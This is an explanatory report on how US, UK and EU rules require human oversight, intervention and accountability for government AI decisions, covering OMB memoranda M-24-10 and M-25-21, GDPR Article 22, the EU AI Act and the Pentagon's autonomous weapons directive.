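# Human intervention and accountability when government AI makes decisions that affect rights or safety

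## What US agencies must do, and the exception for urgent automatic action

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect benefit fraud, identify criminal suspects, support medical diagnosis and control traffic. An error can deprive a person of money, liberty, health or life. Human intervention and accountability are two of the main protections. Intervention means a person stops, changes or reverses something the system does. Accountability means an identified person or body must explain a decision, accept consequences for it and put it right.

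Human intervention and accountability are hard to provide when a system handles thousands of cases a month or has to act within seconds. US federal policy calls for human oversight of AI that affects rights or safety. It also allows some automatic actions that must happen before anyone could approve them, and leaves each agency to work out how people will oversee and answer for those actions.

### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

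The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the federal budget and oversees how agencies manage their work. Its director issues numbered memoranda, which agency heads must carry out.

In March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety. Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, issued it as memorandum M-24-10. Russell Vought, the director under President Trump, rescinded it on 3 April 2025 and replaced it with new rules in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

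Both memoranda bind executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. They do not bind state or city governments, the Government Accountability Office or the Federal Election Commission. They cover AI that contractors develop or use on an agency's behalf, but they bind contractors only through that agency.

Each memorandum, according to a footnote, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant whose benefits stop because of a faulty system therefore has to rely on other law, such as the statute that provides the benefit. OMB itself supervises compliance through agency reports and periodic reviews.

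The rules also leave out some automatic systems. OMB's definition of AI excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". The memoranda therefore don't cover a program that suspends every payment above a fixed sum, however serious the effect, though they do cover one that has learned from past cases which payments look fraudulent.

Most of the duties apply only to a narrower group of uses. M-24-10 had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. M-25-21 merges them into "high-impact AI", which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on listed interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. Agencies have to judge when an output influences a decision enough to be a "principal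 basis" for it. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

### The 2024 clause in three steps

Young's clause on human oversight was one of a list of minimum practices, alongside testing, impact assessment and monitoring. Together with its footnote, it asked agencies to do the following:

1. Identify the decisions and actions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability.
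2. Where immediate human intervention in such a decision or action is not practicable, make sure that the AI has a fail-safe, meaning a design feature that limits harm when the AI errs or fails.
3. Settle who will oversee the AI and answer for it, even where no person can approve the action in time.

The 2024 clause required agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional oversight, and one system may make several kinds of decision. A benefits system might rank claims by risk, ask claimants for documents, suspend payments and close cases. An agency could leave the ranking to the AI and still conclude that suspending payments needed additional oversight. Young did not list the restricted decisions or require a person to approve each one beforehand. "Additional" oversight could mean prior approval, but the wording allows other arrangements.

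The fail-safe duty covered only actions or decisions the agency had identified, which the text calls "such an action or decision", and applied only when a person could not step in immediately. OMB did not define "practicable" or "fail-safe" in either memorandum.

The footnote's only example of an action that cannot wait for a person is an AI-enabled safety mechanism that may have to act immediately and automatically to prevent harm. OMB considered it impracticable to require a person to approve the activation in that case, but agencies "must still determine the appropriate oversight and accountability processes" for such a use.

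This exception removes only the need for human approval at the moment of activation. An agency that relies on it must still test the system before use, assess its impact and monitor it. The footnote does not prevent a person from reversing the action soon afterward, and OMB's insistence on oversight suggests that someone should be able to.

The safety mechanism is the AI system that acts to prevent harm in the outside world, while the fail-safe protects people when that system acts wrongly or does not act at all. A mechanism that shuts off a gas supply, for example, needs a fail-safe because cutting off gas by mistake can also hurt people.

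### What changed in April 2025

Vought shortened the heading of the clause, kept the footnote, and rewrote most of what stood between them.

| | Young, M-24-10 | Vought, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the AI may not take alone | Agencies must assess their uses to "identify any decisions or actions" of this kind | No such duty |
| General standard | "Additional" oversight, intervention and accountability for the identified decisions | Oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
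| When a fail-safe is due | "When immediate human intervention is not practicable" | "When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| What the fail-safe must do | Minimise the risk of significant harm | The same |
| Footnote on safety mechanisms | Included | Included, word for word |
| Operator training | Must address problems "such as automation bias" | No mention of automation bias |

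Automation bias, in the last row, is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Vought still requires agencies to train operators to interpret the output and manage the risks.

The most consequential edit changes what must be "practicable". M-24-10, issued in 2024, required a fail-safe where immediate human intervention was not practicable. M-25-21, issued in 2025, requires a fail-safe only where providing one is practicable and fits existing practice. The new duty is wider in one respect, because it covers every high-impact use, including those where a person has plenty of time to step in. But it is also weaker. Under M-24-10, an agency that could provide neither human intervention nor a fail-safe was in breach unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. Under M-25-21, the same agency can answer that a fail-safe was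 not practicable.

The footnote explains when human intervention is impracticable, but the sentence it is attached to no longer mentions that condition. The footnote is now the only place in M-25-21 where OMB recognises that a person may be unable to approve an action in time.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two memoranda for the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, and summarised the change on training and oversight as "Oversight remains." The general duty does remain, but this summary omits the removal of the duty to identify decisions and the new condition on the fail-safe.

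### What a reader may infer from the changes

The wording no longer explicitly requires agencies to identify restricted decisions, but this does not establish that agencies may now hand those decisions to AI. They must still ensure human intervention "suitable" for each high-impact use, and it is difficult to see how an agency could judge what is suitable without asking which decisions are dangerous. On that reading, agencies still have good reason to identify these decisions, but OMB or an inspector can no longer point to an explicit requirement when an agency has not done so.

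OMB gave no reason for the edit. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", which suggests that he wanted fewer prescribed steps. He also told them to keep strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Both instructions are consistent with a shorter clause, but they don't prove that OMB meant to lower the standard of protection.

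The footnote describes an action that has to be immediate to prevent a harm. It does not mention staffing, so it does not establish that a staff shortage makes human intervention impracticable. The exception may also cover more than physical safety equipment, because OMB introduced the safety mechanism with the words "For example". OMB did not indicate which other cases might qualify.

### Whether M-25-21 is still in force

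M-25-21 appears to be current policy in October 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to M-26-15 of 24 June 2026, includes no title announcing an amendment or replacement. A memorandum on another subject could still have changed it, but later guidance still relies on it. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) referred agencies adopting freely licensed language models to M-25-21's requirements. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, applied M-25-21 to hiring in a memorandum of 27 August 2026, telling agencies with high-impact uses to follow the minimum practices or request a waiver.

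National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". For now the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies do not have to reissue older documents. A federal document may therefore concern AI without using that term.

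### Stopping, waivers and pilots

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Vought also requires agencies to have a plan for suspending any high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level, and to stop using it completely where proper risk mitigation is impossible. Young had imposed a similar duty with a deadline of 1 December 2024, though agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

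The duty to stop covers only the AI function, not the whole information system around it. A benefits office can switch off an AI fraud detector and keep paying benefits. The requirement to stop "safely" matters more where the AI protects people, because switching it off may leave them unprotected until staff or simpler equipment take over.

There are two ways for an agency to keep using high-impact AI without meeting all the practices.

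The first is a waiver. Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who promotes and supervises its use of AI. This officer may waive one or more requirements for a specific application after a written risk assessment. The assessment has to show that meeting the requirement would either:

- increase risks to safety or rights overall; or
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

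The officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including human oversight and the fail-safe. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

Young and Vought used the same words for this test, so the texts do not support Langevin's description of it as broader and more permissive than the one before it. In the compliance plans she reviewed, the Department of Labor and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency expected to need no waivers. She listed existing waivers at the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration as undisclosed.

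The second way is a pilot, and here Langevin is right that the rule is new. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if:

- it is of limited scale and duration;
- the Chief AI Officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, when possible, with enough notice to decide; and
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

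OMB set no numerical limit on a pilot's scale or duration. A three-month trial on a few hundred claimants would probably qualify, and a two-year statewide trial probably would not, but the agency decides the limit. Under M-24-10, agencies could use pilots for the final stage of testing, with strong safeguards. That memorandum's exclusions covered evaluating products before purchase and testing in controlled conditions, but not pilots on real cases.

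Agencies may not follow all such rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify agencies' completion of fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI authorities.

### Who is outside the rules

OMB encourages intelligence agencies to apply the minimum practices but does not require them to. M-25-21 also does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Federal law uses that term for information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions.

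M-25-21 does not exempt the Department of Defense as a whole. It would cover an AI system that the department uses to assess medical claims, but not one that forms part of a weapon. For weapons and intelligence systems, Vought refers agencies to separate policies, including the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The president also sets policy in this field directly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a June 2026 directive that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

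### Two examples

Two hypothetical systems show how differently the same clause can work. Both use AI that learned from data, so they fall within OMB's definition.

Example: the payment hold

A federal agency's AI system flags 12,000 benefit payments a month as possible fraud, about 600 every working day, and can suspend them. The agency may never recover money lost to fraud that the system misses, and a claimant whose honest claim is suspended may be unable to pay rent. An official could read any one file before the suspension takes effect, but reading all of them would take a large staff. M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraudulent use of government services is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's action.

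Example: the valve

A federal agency runs a water plant. Its AI system watches the sensors and must close a valve within 8 seconds of detecting contamination, or the contaminated water reaches the people the plant supplies. No operator could study the readings and approve the closure in that time, however many operators the agency employed. A false alarm also does harm, because it may cut off water to a hospital or a fire crew. M-25-21 presumes that safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure are high-impact. (A city's own plant would be outside the memorandum.)

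The valve is similar to the safety mechanism in OMB's footnote. The payment hold is the harder case, because the obstacle to human approval is the number of files and the work of reading them.

### What the main terms mean

OMB uses "oversight", "intervention" and "accountability" together without defining any of them. The footnote refers to "human intervention to approve" an action, which conflates intervention with approval. The examples help to distinguish them.

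- Human approval: a person authorises a particular decision or action before it takes effect. An official who reads a flagged file and then orders the suspension has approved it.
- Human intervention: a person stops, changes or reverses a particular action, before, during or after it. An operator who reopens the valve after a false alarm has intervened, although nobody approved the closure.
- Human oversight: all the ways in which people watch and direct the system, including testing, monitoring and the power to shut it down. A manager who checks the monthly rate of wrongful suspensions oversees the system without deciding any claim.
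- Accountability: an identified person or body must explain a decision, accept consequences for it and put it right. The operator on duty may watch the valve closely and still not be the person who answers for its design.
- Fail-safe: a design feature that limits harm when the AI errs, fails or meets conditions it was not built for. A suspension that lapses after a fixed number of days unless an official confirms it would be one.

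A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state, which is not always "off". If the sensors at the water plant fail, it may be safer to close the valve and supply people from a reserve tank. Leaving the valve as it is could let contaminated water through, and closing it without a reserve would cut off the hospital's water.

M-25-21 requires the person who accepts the remaining risk of a high-impact AI use to sign its impact assessment. That person must also receive any comments from an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system. Affected people must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

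### Three positions on what agencies should do

Neither memorandum requires a person to approve every high-impact decision, and neither sets out what oversight should consist of when nobody can. Three positions compete to fill that gap:

- A person should decide every case that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, and an agency without enough staff for that should automate less.
- AI should be free to act without case-by-case approval inside operating limits, meaning conditions, actions and quantities that accountable officials have authorised beforehand.
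- An agency should have to prove, with evidence from the system in use, that its oversight prevents or corrects errors, whether or not a person approves each case.

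## The case for a person deciding every significant case

Supporters of the first position accept that AI can sort files and point out what looks wrong, but they want an official to decide each significant case before anyone loses money or liberty. In the payment-hold example, the agency would have to hire enough officials to examine every flagged claim, or flag fewer claims.

Four arguments support this position. They differ on whether a person must decide beforehand or can review the decision later.

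### Facts the system was never given

A model that has learned from past cases treats a new claimant like earlier claimants with similar records. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns set out the argument that justice to an individual can require a person to consider the case on its own merits, including features that the system's designers did not anticipate.

Example

The payment-hold system flags a woman because her sister's benefit goes into her bank account. An official calls her and learns that her sister is in hospital and asked her to look after the money. The system had no data about the hospital stay.

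This is a stronger argument for human judgement than for approval beforehand. An official who approves the hold from the same file has no more information than the system had. The missing facts usually come from the claimant, who may not know that she is under suspicion until her payments stop. Unless the official contacts her first, a later review will often be better informed.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), relies on the same reasoning in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires organisations to let people supply "any additional information you may have missed" after an automated decision. Having a person approve a decision beforehand matters most where a correction would come too late, such as after an eviction.

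Discretion also has a cost, because two claimants in the same position may get different answers from different officials.

### A hearing before the person who decides

The second argument is that the state owes people a decision by someone who can hear them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court found New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments unconstitutional, even though people approved every termination. A caseworker recommended each one, a supervisor had to agree, and the recipient could send a written statement to a higher official. But recipients could not appear in person, give evidence orally or question witnesses against them before the payments stopped. The Court also noted that a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing.

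Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly medical documents, and claimants who later won received back payments.

The right to be heard may therefore require a hearing before the government acts, or may allow one afterwards. If the payment hold affects people who depend on the benefit for food and rent, *Goldberg* is the closer precedent, although a court might treat a short suspension differently from a termination. Neither case concerned AI, but *Goldberg* shows that human approval may not be enough, because an official who signs without hearing the claimant does not satisfy the right to be heard either.

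### Powers that belong to officials

Legislation usually gives a named official or agency the power to decide, and they may not freely pass it on. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators settle some questions that Congress had assigned to the Commission. A federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate to its own subordinates but needs clear authority from Congress to delegate to outsiders. Outsiders may still supply facts and advice.

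The ruling applies to software only by analogy. Supporters of having a person decide each significant case would compare a fraud score to outside advice, which an official may consider, and an automatic suspension to giving away the power to decide. An agency could answer that the software is its own tool, much like a formula its staff wrote.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. The majority of the Federal Court held that the tax office had not decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. Requiring a human decision therefore worked against the taxpayer. A dissenting judge thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

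Of the four arguments, this one most clearly requires an official at the time of the decision. If the agency had no power to let software suspend a payment, the suspension was unlawful from the start. A reviewer can replace it with a valid decision a month later, but the claimant will have gone without the money for that month. But a legislature can remove this objection by passing a law that allows the software to decide.

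### Someone to blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made the argument from blame about weapons. If a weapon that chooses its own targets commits an atrocity, he argued, it is unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for a choice they did not control, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

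Those who want a person to decide each significant case can extend this argument to benefits or policing. An official who wrongly stops a payment can explain herself, apologise and face discipline. Someone who reviews the case later can answer only for the review, so under this argument, a person must be responsible for the decision before the harm occurs.

It does not follow that this person must approve every case. A senior official who chose to use the system, knowing its error rate, may deserve more blame than a clerk who approved one of its outputs. M-25-21 already requires a named person to sign for the remaining risk. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, similarly states that organisations cannot transfer their responsibility by letting an AI system handle the work. Sparrow would answer that choosing to use a system is different from controlling what it does,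 and that the difference grows as the system becomes more autonomous.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
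- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In an ICO article, *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, Binns and Gallo discuss how organisations should put these safeguards in place. A public agency will usually need the other exception, which applies only when a law permits the automation.

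The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender would not have the information needed to explain the score, and the company that had it could say it had made no decision.

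Boardman pointed out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it. The CJEU did not settle whether German law authorised the scoring. It returned that question to the court in Wiesbaden, according to the law firm Michalsons.

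A government agency may therefore need more than an official at the end of the process. If the payment-hold system gives each claim a risk score and staff suspend nearly every claim above a certain number, the score may be the decision. The CJEU's phrase "draws strongly" resembles OMB's "principal basis", and neither body set a percentage.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person.

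The Act allows most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. To use such data in a solely automated decision, a public body generally needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. Many benefit claims contain health data, so these limits could apply to a large part of a payment-hold system.

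*Humans in the Lead* (2026), Shoosmiths' legal report for London's local authorities, explains that human review now has two functions in UK law. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a task that data protection law requires. The ICO calls the first "human involvement" and reserves "human intervention" for a review that the affected person requests after the decision.

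The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets a demanding test for human involvement. The reviewer must examine every decision before the organisation applies it, while it is still possible to change the result. Spot checks do not count because they leave some cases unchecked. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before anyone knows the facts of a particular case. The ICO gives automatically freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant, and the payment hold is very similar.

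The ICO consulted on this draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and in November 2026 still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. It must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

The ICO also says that organisations using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, must assess the whole chain of machine decisions, and that human input at one point in the chain is not necessarily meaningful involvement. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the ICO's call for evidence, which opened on 8 October 2026.

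### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, including some that use no personal data. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments in force since 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state.

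Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An agency could meet the requirement by monitoring the system and having the power to override it.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. No one may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's introductory recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this is because a wrong match has serious consequences. The recitals also allow one of the two people to be the system's operator.

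This is the closest the Act comes to the first position, but the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the government uses in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

None of this binds agencies yet. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

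The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

### What the reviewer must have

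Article 22 of the GDPR does not describe the reviewer, but European regulators did so in guidance. By 2019, the ICO and the European Data Protection Board were both asking for reviewers with the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. The newer AI Act goes further, and its Article 26 sets staff requirements for organisations that use high-risk systems.

| | ICO draft guidance | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
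|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Competence and training, including awareness of automation bias |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to carry out oversight, with the means to override the output or stop the system |
| Information | The relevant data and factors; in a later review, also the person's own evidence | Understanding of what the system can and cannot do, and tools to interpret its output |
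| Time | Review before the decision applies; no minimum time per case | No minimum time per case; staff must have the "necessary support" |

The last row is the weakest. Even a reviewer with full authority and good training can do little with a file in 30 seconds, and neither text limits how many cases one person may handle.

### When approval cannot come in time

Article 22 of the GDPR contains no exception for urgency, so an agency that cannot involve a person before the decision must rely on one of the article's three exceptions.

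In the UK, an organisation may make most such decisions automatically and offer review afterwards. It must respond to a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex. That may be soon enough for someone refused a licence, but a month is far too long for a claimant whose rent is due on Friday. The US Supreme Court's concern in *Goldberg* applies fully to that claimant.

Under a separate rule, UK police may leave out the usual safeguards, including telling the person about the decision, for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. They must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. According to the official text of *Automated processing and significant decisions* (2018), the opening section of these police rules, the rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The listed reasons concern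 secrecy and protection more than speed, and do not include a shortage of reviewers.

The AI Act lets police start some uses of biometric identification before they have permission. When they search recorded images for a particular suspect, Article 26, as it stood in May 2026, gives them up to 48 hours after starting to ask a judge or an independent authority for permission. For live identification in public places, Article 5 gives them 24 hours in urgent cases. If permission is refused, the police must stop and delete the data. The permission covers use of the system and does not replace human judgement about a match. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the recorded-image search alone.

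The data protection rules do not cover the valve, because closing it involves no personal data and decides nothing about a particular person. The AI Act does cover safety components in water supply, but Article 14 would require a way to override or stop the system, not approval of each closure. Those who want a person to decide every significant case can accept this with little loss to their argument, because in those 8 seconds there is no claimant to hear and no personal history to consider. The payment hold may also act within seconds, but it is a judgement about someone who could have given an explanation.

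### A signature without judgement

The main objection to this position is that an official can satisfy the rule by signing whatever the system recommends. The agency then has a named official and a record of approval, but the software makes the decisions.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most of the employers it engaged with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed scores and selected candidates by hand. In one of the regulator's case studies, the tool grades candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

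Supporters reply that such a signature breaks the rule. The ICO treats the rejections of candidates marked red as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, while a candidate marked green in the same process may have had a proper human decision. On this view, the objection shows that some organisations ignore the rule, which is a reason to enforce it.

The reply is sound in law, but its consequences depend on the country. An EU agency whose reviewers merely sign has made a prohibited decision, unless an exception applies. A UK organisation in the same position can usually continue if it admits that the decision is automated and offers the safeguards. UK ministers may also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. The 2025 Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. The rules on automated decisions do not apply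 to their processes if these include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", apparently even if nobody uses that opportunity.

Enforcement also requires a way to tell whether reviewers examine cases or just sign off on them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods for the AI Act, from simple checklists to costly studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have training and an override button, but only evidence from their decisions can show whether they use them, and whether they catch errors when they do.

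Meaningful review also takes time. Ten officials working seven hours a day would have seven minutes for each of the 600 files that the payment-hold system flags. That may be enough to read a short file, but rarely enough to call the claimant and check what she says. A supporter of this position has to accept either the cost of a larger staff or fewer investigations and some money lost to fraud.

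## The case for automatic action within limits approved beforehand

A larger staff would help with the payment hold but not with the valve, and supporters of the second position base their argument on the valve. When waiting for a person causes the harm, they want people to approve the conditions for automatic action in advance, monitor the system as a whole and keep the power to stop it.

Safety engineers let many machines act automatically within limits approved beforehand. An engineer decides how much current should trip a circuit breaker, and people test it and reset it after it trips, but nobody authorises each trip.

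The argument works only if the delay itself causes the harm. It does not support automatic action by an agency that could wait a day with little harm, however convenient that action might be.

### From approving an action to approving limits

An official who approves a single action looks at one situation and says yes or no. An official who approves actions beforehand has to describe every situation in which the answer would be yes. That description becomes the system's operating limits. For the valve, the officials could write it in six steps:

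1. List the permitted actions. The system may close one valve. It may not reopen the valve or control the pumps.
2. Set the triggering conditions. Two separate sensors must both show contamination above a stated level.
3. Fix the place. The authorisation covers one supply line at one plant, so the same software at another plant needs its own.
4. Limit the duration. An operator must inspect the line within 30 minutes of a closure, and the authorisation itself runs out after a year.
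5. Cap the effect. A closure may cut off only the district that the reserve tank can supply.
6. Name who may change the limits. The plant manager may tighten them, but only the official who signed for the risk may loosen them.

In Step 5, officials make a choice in advance that an operator would otherwise make under pressure. If contamination arrives when the reserve tank is nearly empty, they must already have decided whether it is worse to cut off the hospital or to send it contaminated water.

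When limits are approved beforehand, the record shows who approved them and whether a closure fell within them, rather than who approved that closure, as it would with case-by-case approval. A closure outside the limits is unauthorised even if it turns out well.

### Directive 3000.09

The US military has had a written policy of this kind for weapons since 2012. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The version described here is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. (The department also uses the name Department of War.)

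The directive applies whether or not a weapon uses AI. It leaves out mines, cyber tools and unarmed vehicles.

#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. The phrase cannot mean that a person approves every shot, because the directive permits weapons that choose their own targets.

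Human judgement therefore comes mostly beforehand, when a commander decides whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input.

The department kept the wording when it revised the directive in 2023. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) noted that the wording had been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the decision to keep it as a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity.

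A flexible phrase is somewhat useful, since a ship's missile defence and a drone that searches for tanks need different controls. But it does little to help an official decide whether a particular design passes, or to help anyone show later that the design should have failed.

#### Supervised and unsupervised weapons

The directive distinguishes weapons by what the operator does:

- With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the targets. These can be individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The weapon may track them, time the shot and steer itself.
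- With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself. The operator can step in and end the attack before it causes unacceptable damage.
- An unsupervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets itself, but its design does not give an operator that chance to step in.

If the operator does nothing, a semi-autonomous weapon has no target and does not attack, but a supervised autonomous weapon attacks anyway.

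Supervision lets an operator intervene, but its value depends on how much time the operator has. When a missile will arrive within seconds, the operator may be able to stop a defensive system only after its first mistaken shot.

#### Defence against sudden or massed attacks

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use.

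They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before it enters use, they must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in its environment, and that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive drops this senior review for some defensive weapons that have to act fast. The main exemption covers a weapon only if:

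- an operator supervises it;
- it attacks equipment, such as incoming missiles, and does not select people as targets;
- it defends a base with personnel, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board; and
- it is there to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks".

In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more weapons at once than defenders could deal with one at a time. A similar exemption covers defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

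The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still pass testing and a legal review, and the rule on human judgement still applies. Officials must also document why the weapon qualifies, and commanders may not use it for other purposes without approval from the senior review.

The directive allows automatic defence against saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive together, as well as against fast attacks. This is a weak precedent for an agency with 600 flagged payments a day, because an official can leave a file until the next day at the cost of some money, while missiles have to be stopped immediately.

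### Whether the 2023 directive is still current

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

The memorandum does not explain what should change in the directive. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, and also for AI that people can control. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition fits the second position closely because it includes monitoring and correction but does not mention approval of each action.

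The order started an argument about what the update should contain. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

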